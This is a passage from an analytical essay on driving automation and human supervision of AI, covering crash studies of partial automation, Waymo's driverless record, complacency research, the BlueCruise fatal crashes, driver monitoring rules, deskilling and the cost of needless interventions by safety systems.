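Something else about the Rogues or their owners probably explains much of the gap. Headlights could be part of the explanation. Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better of the two headlight packages, and their advantage in lane-departure crashes was greatest in the dark, at 43% (IIHS, 2024). But in other IIHS research, headlights of that standard reduced single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%. They should also matter less in rear-end crashes, since the vehicle ahead has tail lights. Drivers who paid extra for ProPILOT may also have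 been more careful.

Cicchino knew how many miles each group drove in total, but not how many were on highways. If ProPILOT owners did more of their driving on highways, that alone would have reduced their crashes on slow roads, and the highway figures would understate the system's benefit. This could explain the rear-end results, but not why the difference in lane-departure crashes was greatest at night.

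Insurance claims don't show a benefit from partial automation either. HLDI found 8% fewer property damage claims for Nissan Rogues with AEB and no further reduction with ProPILOT. But this is weak evidence against a benefit, because so few claims come from highways that a real reduction there could be hard to detect.

For the BMWs, Cicchino had to leave out rear-end crashes, because the cars with partial automation also had a better version of AEB. Their lane-departure crash rate did not differ significantly from that of BMWs with lane departure prevention alone. But the cars with partial automation had only 72 such crashes on highways, and the confidence interval allows for either a substantial benefit or a moderate harm.

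David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". This is a sensible default for a system with no proven safety benefit, but the studies do not rule out an effect on crashes. They also cover early designs, and newer ones may be better or worse.

### Why crash records leave the question open

All these studies identify what equipment a car had, but none could determine whether it was on when the car crashed. This matters mainly for partial automation, which a driver has to switch on, because most drivers leave AEB on. In a trial that Cicchino cites, drivers used Volvo's system on 8% to 20% of their highway miles, depending on the version. Drivers who used General Motors' Super Cruise had it on for an average of 40% of the highway miles where it was available, but nobody used it in 28% of the vehicles that had it.

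A system's benefits and harms are harder to detect when drivers use it for only part of their driving. Suppose drivers use a system on 40% of their highway miles, and it prevents a quarter of their crashes while it is on. If crashes would otherwise be spread evenly over all highway miles, the system will reduce highway crashes by only 10%. If it instead caused a quarter more crashes while on, the total would rise by only 10%. Cicchino's samples were too small to detect either effect reliably.

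The same arithmetic is another reason to doubt that ProPILOT caused the whole 26% gap. At 40% use, it would have had to prevent 65% of the rear-end crashes that AEB alone would not have prevented during that use. At 20% use, preventing every such crash would have reduced the total by only 20%.

Manufacturers can often tell when a system was on, but comparing crash rates with it on and off can mislead, because drivers use partial automation mostly on highways, which are safer per mile. According to Cicchino, interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the US in 2021 but had 10% of the crashes, so their crash rate was about a third of the rate on other roads. If drivers used a system only on interstates, it would appear to prevent about two thirds of crashes even if it had no effect.

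Goodall (2024), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined this problem in crash rates published by one manufacturer, which Cicchino identifies as Tesla. The rates implied that the company's cars crashed 43% less often with the more automated mode engaged, but the difference fell to 10% after Goodall adjusted for road type. Cicchino also cites a 2022 study of General Motors cars, which found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between cars with and without Super Cruise.

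Even an excellent partial automation system could prevent only a small share of all crashes. In 2021, 6% of the crashes that American police recorded were rear-end or unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstates. A system that drivers used for half of their interstate miles could prevent at most about 3% of all crashes, and AEB would already prevent some of those. Crashes that partial automation causes would reduce this benefit. In 2026, federal investigators concluded that drivers' overreliance on BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, had contributed to two fatal crashes, according to Axios.

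PARTS has proposed measuring the miles that cars drive with each system engaged. Tesla is now a member, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. If members share those mileage records, researchers could compare the same cars on the same roads with partial automation on and off. They would still have to account for drivers switching it off when conditions become difficult.

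### Driverless cars

If partial automation has not clearly reduced crashes, the AI may be driving badly or the human may be supervising badly. Driverless cars help tell these explanations apart, because they have no supervisor at the wheel.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police, and they ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that they also had 81% fewer injury crashes.

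The result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Given chance variation in that count alone, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 75%. The result also varied widely by city. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

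The comparison also depends on judgement. Companies had to report trivial bumps to the government, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each driverless crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Across all the companies with automated cars, they counted 22% of 736 crashes as reportable. A stricter or looser standard would change the 68%. Real drivers also fail to report many crashes that meet this standard, which makes the human record look better than it is.

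Waymo's cars might also have had easier routes than the average driver in the same areas. The method PARTS uses gives a rough check on this. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers. Even if easier routes or uneven reporting explained that whole difference, adjusting for it would still leave Waymo's rate of hitting the vehicle ahead $1 - 0.09/0.60$, or 85%, lower than the human rate. A reduction that large is hard to explain without better driving.

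An AI can therefore drive unsupervised more safely than people do, at least in these cities. But Waymo's cars operate only in certain areas and carry expensive sensors, while the systems in private cars still can't manage many routine situations. Waymo's results don't mean that partial automation would be safer if drivers stopped supervising it.

A supervised car's crash rate depends on how often the AI makes dangerous mistakes and what share of them the human misses. Waymo's cars had about 1.3 crashes per million miles, which implies about 4 for the human drivers. Suppose an AI makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles. Its supervisor must catch 96% of them to match ordinary drivers and nearly 99% to match Waymo. If the AI makes only 10, the supervisor must catch 60% to match ordinary drivers and 87% to match Waymo. Better software therefore makes the supervisor's task easier, provided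 that the supervisor doesn't pay less attention as mistakes become rarer.

Crash rates for the partial automation now on sale reflect the combined performance of the software and its human supervisor, so they can't be used to determine which is the weak point. A cleaner test would compare the same software with and without a supervisor. Waymo has run its cars both ways, and 25 of its 89 reportable crashes happened under supervision. But companies don't have to publish their mileage, and Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate whether its supervisors made the cars safer.

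## Do people stop paying attention under either design?

A supervised car's safety depends on its supervisor paying attention, and people are bad at watching for rare mistakes. A guardian leaves the driving to the person, so inattention should be less of a problem. But people may take more risks when they know a guardian is there, and they may get worse at anything the machine does for them.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

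In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well people keep watch over a radar screen. Mackworth had participants watch a clock-like dial for two hours. Its hand moved one step at a time but occasionally jumped two, and they had to report the double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Shorter sessions, breaks and feedback helped.

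People who supervise a partially automated car show the same decline. In a 40-minute simulated drive, they detected fewer hazards as time went on. They also reported a high workload and stress, so watching the road for the car's mistakes takes effort.

The signals in such experiments come far more often than the mistakes of a good driving system. If an AI makes 10 dangerous mistakes per million miles, or one every 100,000 miles, someone who drives 14,000 miles a year would encounter one about every seven years and might have a second or two to react.

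*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of industrial plants who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the rest, including watching the automation and taking over when it fails. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge thought that even a highly motivated person could not watch for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour. An alarm could detect the faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

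Taking over is even harder. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who looks up from a phone has almost no time to do the same. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

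### The complacency experiments

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how much people miss. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described the main experiment in detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Twenty-four adults flew a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while the computer monitored four gauges and corrected most malfunctions. When the computer missed a malfunction, the person had ten seconds to press a key. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the two manual tasks but also to supervise the automation, which they said was not completely reliable.

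Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. In every block, the computer caught 14 of them (87.5%) for one group of people and nine (56%) for another. For a third group, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

People with variable automation soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the computer missed, while people with constant automation caught only about a third. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Whether the constant automation was good or poor made no significant difference. People became complacent because the automation was consistent, even when it missed seven malfunctions in every ten minutes.

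A less reliable machine can therefore be safer overall when a person supervises it. The consistently good automation missed 12.5% of malfunctions, and its supervisors missed about two thirds of those, so roughly 8% got past both. The variable automation missed 28% on average, but its supervisors missed at most a fifth of those, so 6% or less got past both. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off without warning. People who had worked with constant automation improved but never caught up with the others.

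When people had only the gauges to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently whether the automation was constant or variable. The complacency in this experiment therefore came from dividing attention. This matters for driving because partial automation frees drivers to do other things, such as use their phones.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that both experts and novices show it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow a machine's faulty advice or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Training and instructions don't prevent this bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

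Onnasch and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance, but people did worse when the automation failed. The harm was greatest when the machine went beyond presenting information and chose what to do, which is also the difference between a warning system and an AI that acts under supervision. A company that tests its product only in routine conditions will therefore see the improvement without learning how people perform when the automation fails.

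### What drivers do with partial automation

Road studies find the same tendency. Drivers using partial automation handled phones and other devices more than when they drove by hand, and they looked away from the road for longer at a time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reviews these studies in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

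Part of this difference may come from where drivers use the system. But distraction also grows as individual drivers get used to a system. Reagan and colleagues (2021), from IIHS and MIT, lent cars to a small group of drivers for four weeks. By the end of the month, those using Volvo's partial automation were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. The NTSB also cites research comparing two generations of one carmaker's system. The newer one steered for longer without interruption, and its drivers spent considerably more time on other activities.

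Many owners of partially automated cars misunderstand what the system can do. In a survey that the NTSB cites, between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Owners of all three makes surveyed thought doing other things was safer with the system on than while driving by hand.

Reminders to pay attention change what drivers do, but don't necessarily make them pay attention. Mueller and colleagues (2025) followed people using Tesla's Autopilot, which at that time checked for a hand on the wheel by sensing small turning forces. On average, the drivers got a first reminder every 3.2 miles. They learned to nudge the wheel before the warnings escalated, and kept doing other things in between. In an earlier fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had sensed the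 driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

Recent crash counts are weak evidence of whether Tesla's drivers are less attentive than others. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported to the government 2,439 crashes involving partial automation, about 85% of the national total. But most of Tesla's reports began with data the car transmitted automatically, whereas Ford learned of one fatal crash from a post on an owners' forum. The count also doesn't include miles driven, so nobody can convert it into a crash rate.

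### The BlueCruise crashes

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles within nine days of each other, killing three people. Both were running BlueCruise in its hands-free mode, which works only on highways that Ford has mapped. In both crashes, the driver did not brake or steer before the impact, and the car did not brake automatically.

The first crash was on Interstate 10 in San Antonio at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February. Investigators could not establish why a Honda had stopped in the centre lane, though its driver was very drunk. The road was straight and lit, and traffic was light. A car ahead of the Ford changed lanes in time. The Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds, but was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The Ford hit the Honda at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver.

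BlueCruise has a camera on the steering column that tracks the driver's eyes. It sounded two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after the driver had looked away for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the screen three times, for a total of four seconds, and glanced at the road for 0.4 seconds or less after each look. The monitoring system classified the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

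It did so because Ford had defined distraction as looking away continuously for more than five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. Under that rule, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat indefinitely without an alert. Such a driver would see the road 4% of the time and travel about 540 feet during each look away at 75 mph.

A fifth of a second is rarely long enough to recognise an unexpected hazard. In laboratory work that the NTSB cites, people could spot hazards in road video clips lasting a quarter to half a second when half the clips contained one. When only 1% of clips did, people given a brief view missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. A driver on a quiet highway at night is much closer to the second situation, and a stopped car is also harder to recognise than an obvious intrusion into the lane.

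The second crash was on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane of a work zone, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and both other drivers died. The NTSB estimated that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit. The eye-tracking camera recorded the driver as looking at the windshield throughout the last five seconds before the crash, but a still image showed an object resembling a phone in the driver's left hand, at the top of the steering wheel.

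Investigators recreated the position with another driver in the same model of car. When the driver looked straight at a phone held there, the system consistently classified the gaze as directed at the windshield, because the camera could track the driver's eyes but could not detect an object between them and the road.

The NTSB blamed overreliance on the automation in both cases, and found no sign that the San Antonio driver had misunderstood BlueCruise. The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence against the supervised design because the driver was drunk and doing 72 mph in a work zone, which is dangerous in any car. The San Antonio driver was sober, had owned the car since it was new and had responded to both alerts. The two crashes show how supervision can fail while a driver complies with the monitoring system, but they are too few to show how often it fails.

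### Why the guardian failed too

Both cars also had automatic emergency braking, which was switched on and had no known faults. In San Antonio it never requested braking, and investigators could not determine exactly why because of a recording failure. In Philadelphia, the Ford's sensors detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, probably by radar alone. The camera had detected no threat, so the system's confidence was too low to trigger braking. It requested a driver warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

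Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. Radar also picks up signs and bridges, and a car that braked hard for each of them would endanger the traffic behind it. For the same reason, Ford had designed BlueCruise's cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. The owner's manual does not mention this limit.

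Having both a supervisor and a guardian helps less when they tend to miss the same hazards. If a driver and a guardian each miss one hazard in ten, both would miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but the rate could be close to one in ten if they fail in the same situations. A stopped car on a fast road at night is hard for both, because drivers don't expect one and radar can't easily distinguish it from roadside metal.

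A new federal standard should make the guardian more useful in such crashes. From September 2029, most new American cars must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, in daylight or darkness, and must at least start braking at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance it would need to stop from 62 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, this lower impact speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. But the standard does not set how early a car must brake when travelling above 62 mph, so this benefit is not guaranteed.

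Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KVIA, a Texas television station. That is a fair reading of the findings, but it is not reassuring, because it means the system largely worked as Ford designed it.

### Keeping a supervisor attentive

Eye tracking is clearly better than sensing hands on the wheel, as the Williston crash shows, but how well it works depends heavily on the rules applied to what the camera records. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, sets stricter rules for its top ratings.

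| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Longest look away before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Alert after a total of 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so the European rule on repeated looks should have produced an alert that Ford's rule did not. Another alert might not have prevented the crash, though, because the driver had looked up after each of the earlier ones and then gone back to the screen.

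If the driver ignores BlueCruise's first visual or audible alert, the system moves to a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally slows the car to about 6 mph or stops it. But a driver who glances up at each alert never reaches those later stages. A better system would respond to this pattern over several minutes, for example by switching hands-free driving off for the rest of the trip after a few alerts. NTSB (2026) has called for federal performance standards for driver monitoring. Its recommendations include systems that warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and that can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it.

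Better monitoring can show only where drivers are looking. No camera in these cars could detect that a driver was watching the road but thinking about something else. The NTSB therefore considers it a stronger approach to design the automation so that drivers stay involved.

One way to keep drivers attentive is to share the steering with them. The driver can adjust the car's path within its lane with light force on the wheel, without switching the system off. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), whose work NTSB describes, found that this makes lane centring less precise but improves drivers' engagement. Drivers can feel that the car doesn't hold its line perfectly, which discourages them from relying on it. This fits the complacency experiments, in which varying imperfections kept people alert. But shared steering works only with hands on the wheel, so a carmaker that sells hands-free driving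 can't use it.

Another way is to hand the whole task back at intervals. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three flight tasks for ten minutes, returned it to the person for ten, and repeated the cycle four times. People performed some of their other tasks better while the automation was on, and they showed no visible decline when they took the automated task back. The groups were small, with six people for each automated task.

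Adding failures on purpose would be a riskier way to keep people alert. Bainbridge warned that operators would then distrust the system, and described a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse. The operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work. A supervisor who checks everything thoroughly saves little effort, so people who approve an AI agent's commands one by one are also tempted to stop reading them.

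### Do drivers lean on a guardian?

A guardian gives the driver nothing to supervise, but drivers who feel safer with one may drive faster or leave less room, which offsets some of the safety it adds. Researchers call this *risk compensation*.

The best-known evidence comes from anti-lock brakes, which Pratt counted among the early guardians. They stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved Safety through Technical Measures?*, followed a Munich taxi company that ran otherwise identical cabs with and without them. Over three years, the two groups had about the same accident rate. Observers posing as passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lane less accurately.

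Automatic emergency braking (AEB) seems less likely to have this effect. Taxi drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working on any wet road and learn by experiment how much harder they can now drive. Most drivers seldom feel AEB working and have no safe way to find out what it can do. When it does brake, the experience is unpleasant enough that few would want to repeat it.

Crash records support this view, though only indirectly. The 49% reduction in rear-end crashes already includes the effect of any extra risks drivers took, so compensation can have offset only part of the benefit. If AEB had encouraged drivers to look at their phones, they should also have had more crashes of kinds that it doesn't prevent. But Mazdas with AEB had fewer property damage claims overall, and in the PARTS mileage study other vehicles hit cars with AEB from behind slightly less often. Careful people may have been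 more likely to buy AEB when it was optional, which could hide a small increase in risk-taking.

A much better guardian could make drivers more likely to stop paying attention. If a car could prevent almost any crash by steering as well as braking, a driver could hold the wheel roughly straight and read a message while the car made the corrections. The guardian would in practice be driving unsupervised. The smooth corrections that drivers preferred in the Silverstone experiment could make this more tempting than harsh last-second takeovers would. To keep people from depending on it, a guardian may need to make its corrections noticeable or use the same eye-tracking cameras as a supervised car.

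### Does a guardian keep people in practice?

The guardian should have its clearest advantage in preserving people's skills. Bainbridge observed that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the judgement of how strongly and when to act. An expert operator who spends years watching an automatic plant may lose that expertise. Yet the operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. She concluded that the most successful automation, which needs human help least often, may require the most spending on training.

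A driver with a guardian still steers, brakes and judges traffic. If the guardian fails to act, the driver is already steering and knows where the other cars are. The driver also loses little emergency skill, because even without automatic emergency braking, most drivers brake at full force too rarely to become good at it.

This reasoning holds only if the interventions are rare and people notice them. The smooth filter at Silverstone intervened so often that, without its on-screen arrows, a learner might never find out which mistakes it had corrected. A guardian should therefore report its corrections, especially to learners.

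The reasoning also fails when the AI takes over part of the work while the person's hands stay busy. In a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for growths while an AI examines the same video and marks suspicious places on the screen. The doctor still does all the manual work but no longer has to do all the searching.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after, all without AI assistance. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.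 The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026).

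| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved significantly with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, their detection rate was almost the same after the AI period as before it, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly learned anything.

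The Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes both a fall in the detection rate from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall, and a rise to about 31%. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Where an AI does improve an expert's results, the expert has more reason to rely on it, and those results could fall further when it is switched off. Hospitals could check for such a decline by having doctors work without the AI on some days and comparing their detection rates on those days over time.

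## What do needless interventions cost?

Dangerous actions are rare, so most of the actions that even an accurate guardian blocks will be safe. Suppose one action in 100,000 is dangerous, and a guardian blocks 90% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones. In a million actions, it will block 9 dangerous ones and about 4,000 safe ones, or roughly 440 needless blocks for each correct one. A programmer who types 200 commands a day under this guardian would run into about four needless blocks a week and a correct one about every two years.

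The same problem affects collision warnings for drivers, which Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, examined. Because collisions are so rare, the usefulness of a warning depends on its *posterior probability*, which is the chance that the danger is real given that the alarm has sounded. If $p$ is the share of actions that are dangerous, $h$ the share of dangerous actions that the guardian blocks, and $f$ the share of safe actions that it blocks, then

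$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{block}) = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

In the example, this is 0.22%. For half of the blocks to be right, $f$ would have to fall to $p\,h/(1-p)$, or about 1 in 110,000.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Needless blocks for each correct one | False-block rate at which half of blocks are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.4 | 1 in 110 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.4 | 1 in 1,100 |
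| 1 in 10,000 | 44 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 440 | 1 in 110,000 |

*For a guardian that blocks 90% of dangerous actions. The middle column assumes that it also blocks 0.4% of safe ones.*

A developer could easily miss this problem. If half the actions in a test set are dangerous, 99.6% of this guardian's blocks will be correct, and the problem will appear only when people start using the guardian.

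Cars need far lower error rates than any in the table, because an emergency braking system checks the road many times a second. At ten independent checks a second, a false-block rate of 0.4% would make a car brake needlessly every 25 seconds, and even a rate of 1 in 110,000 would make it do so every three hours. For someone who drives 300 hours a year, the rate would have to be about 1 in 11 million to limit needless braking to once a year.

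### When is a block worth its cost?

A guardian that is usually wrong when it steps in can still be worth having, because a crash costs much more than an unnecessary brake. Let $q$ be the probability that an action is dangerous, given everything the guardian has detected. Let $M$ be the cost of a miss and $N$ the cost of a needless block. Letting the action through costs $qM$ on average, and blocking it costs $(1-q)N$. The guardian should therefore block when

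$$qM > (1-q)N, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{N}{N+M}$$

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless block, the threshold is about 0.1%. The guardian in the example is right in 0.22% of its blocks, so on average they prevent more harm than they cause. But some blocks rest on weaker evidence than others, and the guardian should still drop every block for which $q$ is below 0.1%.

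$M$ should include only the harm that a block prevents. If the person would have noticed nine out of ten dangers in time anyway, $M$ falls to a tenth of its value and the threshold rises to about 1%. The guardian in the example would then do more harm than good. This is one reason a guardian is worth more to a tired driver than to an alert one.

$N$ is harder to estimate because it has three parts. An intervention can cause harm directly, as when a car brakes unnecessarily and the car behind hits it. It can also make people less likely to believe the next warning, and lead them to turn the guardian off.

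### Braking for nothing

American regulators have investigated several carmakers over unwanted braking. NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla in February 2022, after owners made 354 complaints about "phantom braking" in nine months. By the time it closed the case in June 2026, there were about 25,900 reports, or one for every 27 cars, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). None involved a crash or an injury. OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026) reports that complaints fell sharply after Tesla updated its software. The investigation covered Autopilot and related systems, so some of this braking probably came from an AI driving under human supervision.

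NHTSA began investigating Honda's emergency braking in February 2022, with 278 complaints that the CR-V and the Accord had braked needlessly. Six of the complaints alleged a collision with minor injuries. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in April 2024. Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. But according to NHTSA, many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal.

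| Investigation | Cars | Reports | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–2022, and Accord, 2018–2022 | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 incidents |
| Honda Insight, 2019–2022, and Passport, 2019–2023 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 8 people |

The combined figures for the CR-V and Accord come from CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*, and those for the Insight and Passport from NHTSA. They are poor measures of how often cars brake needlessly, because most drivers who experience it probably never report it, and nobody has verified every report. They are more useful for estimating how much harm each needless brake does. In the larger Honda investigation, about one report in 60 involved a crash. The true share of needless brakes that cause a crash is probably much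 lower, because people are more likely to report those that do. If it is less than one in 60, and these crashes are about as bad as those that emergency braking prevents, the physical part of $N$ is less than a sixtieth of $M$. Counting only physical harm, a car should brake even when the chance of a real collision is below 2%.

The total harm also seems to be small. In the PARTS mileage study, cars with automatic emergency braking were hit from behind slightly less often than cars without it, whereas frequent needless stops should have made such crashes more common. That average could still hide a bad car model, which is why regulators examine each model separately. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* also notes complaints from some drivers that automatic brakes kept their cars going straight while they were trying to steer around something. Such cases would not show up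 as rear-end crashes.

### Warnings that nobody believes

People who get many false alarms start to ignore the true ones, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites work by Sorkin and Woods (1985) showing that a person with an alarm may outperform a person without one only if the false alarm rate is fairly low. It also notes that a low rate is hard to achieve when hazards are rare, because a designer who wants few misses has to accept many false alarms.

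Some needless alarms probably damage trust more than others. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish between false alarms, which come at random and make no sense to the driver, and unnecessary alarms, which come when the algorithm judges a situation hazardous and the driver does not. For example, an unnecessary alarm may sound when the car ahead slows to turn into a side street. The driver knows the car will be gone in a second, but the software detects only a closing gap. The driver can at least work out what set the alarm off. But the carmaker's engineers may count this alarm as correct, so they could believe their system gives far fewer needless warnings than its users would report.

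Medicine has the clearest record of people dismissing warnings. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that can interact, the hospital's software usually shows an alert, which the doctor can override. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

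Many of those overrides are correct. The patient may have taken both drugs for years, or the doctor may already have planned the blood tests that make the combination safe. But overriding becomes dangerous when it turns into a habit. Doctors who read every alert and dismiss 90% of them may still act on nearly all the important ones, while doctors who dismiss 90% without reading them miss about 90% of the important ones too. The override rate is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the alerts are working. To find out, a hospital would have to check what happened to the patients or ask experts to review a sample of the overrides.

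Loss of trust matters less for a safety system that acts by itself. Automatic emergency brakes work whether or not the driver trusts them, as long as they are switched on.

### Turning the guardian off

A guardian protects nobody while it is off. If all drivers face the same risk, a guardian that can prevent 95% of crashes will prevent only 47.5% if half of drivers turn it off. One that can prevent only 60% will prevent 54% if 90% of drivers leave it on.

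Drivers switch off lane departure prevention far more often than emergency braking. Cicchino cites research showing that only about half of drivers leave lane departure prevention on. Volkswagen collected data on emergency braking from more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where drivers are allowed to switch it off. Over more than 12 million trips, drivers turned it off more than ten times in only 0.2% of the cars. The carmakers calculated that drivers had turned it off on less than 0.005% of trips, or fewer than about 600.

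The most likely explanation is that one system bothers people more often than the other. Drivers often cross lane markings on purpose, to give a cyclist room or to change lanes on an empty road without signalling, but they rarely mean to drive straight at a stationary car. IIHS also explains that most people leave crash-avoidance features on because the features are unobtrusive under normal circumstances. The comparison is imperfect because the figures come from different countries and cars.

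The European Union's speed warnings are more like the lane departure case. Since July 2024, every new car sold there has needed a system that gets the speed limit from road signs and maps and warns the driver, usually by beeping, when the car exceeds it. Drivers can switch the system off, but it comes back on each time the car starts. Drivers have complained about constant beeping and warnings based on misread signs, and several carmakers now offer a shortcut for silencing it. Turning the system back on at every start helps drivers who would otherwise have turned it off once and forgotten about it, but not those who routinely use the shortcut when they start the car.

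People who turn a guardian off may be judging sensibly from their own experience. The programmer in the opening example would see hundreds of needless blocks before the first correct one, and even that one would be hard to recognise because the disaster it prevented didn't happen. The benefits show up only in the records of thousands of users, which a person deciding whether to turn the guardian off has usually never seen.

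### Fewer needless blocks, more misses

Designers can reduce needless interventions by stepping in later, by warning before they act, or by fitting better sensors. Waiting helps, Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, because an early alert can be needless if a sensor made a mistake or the situation then changes. Waiting gives the system more readings of the object ahead and gives a pedestrian time to stop at the kerb. But a car that waits too long can no longer stop in time, as in the earlier braking example.

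When dangers are rare, demanding more evidence before every block can make the guardian miss most of them. Suppose the guardian gives each action a danger score, and the scores of safe and dangerous actions follow two bell curves of equal width. If it blocks 90% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones, the centres of the curves are 3.9 standard deviations apart. If its designers then raise the threshold until half of the blocks are right, it will catch only about 27% of dangerous actions. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but designers who can't change the sensors face roughly this trade-off between needless blocks and missed dangers.

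A graded response reduces the cost of being wrong. Suppose a crash costs 1,000 units, a needless brake 10 and a needless warning 1. Suppose also that braking prevents all of the harm and a warning prevents a third of it, which is about the ratio between the 16% and 49% reductions that PARTS found. A warning is then worth giving when

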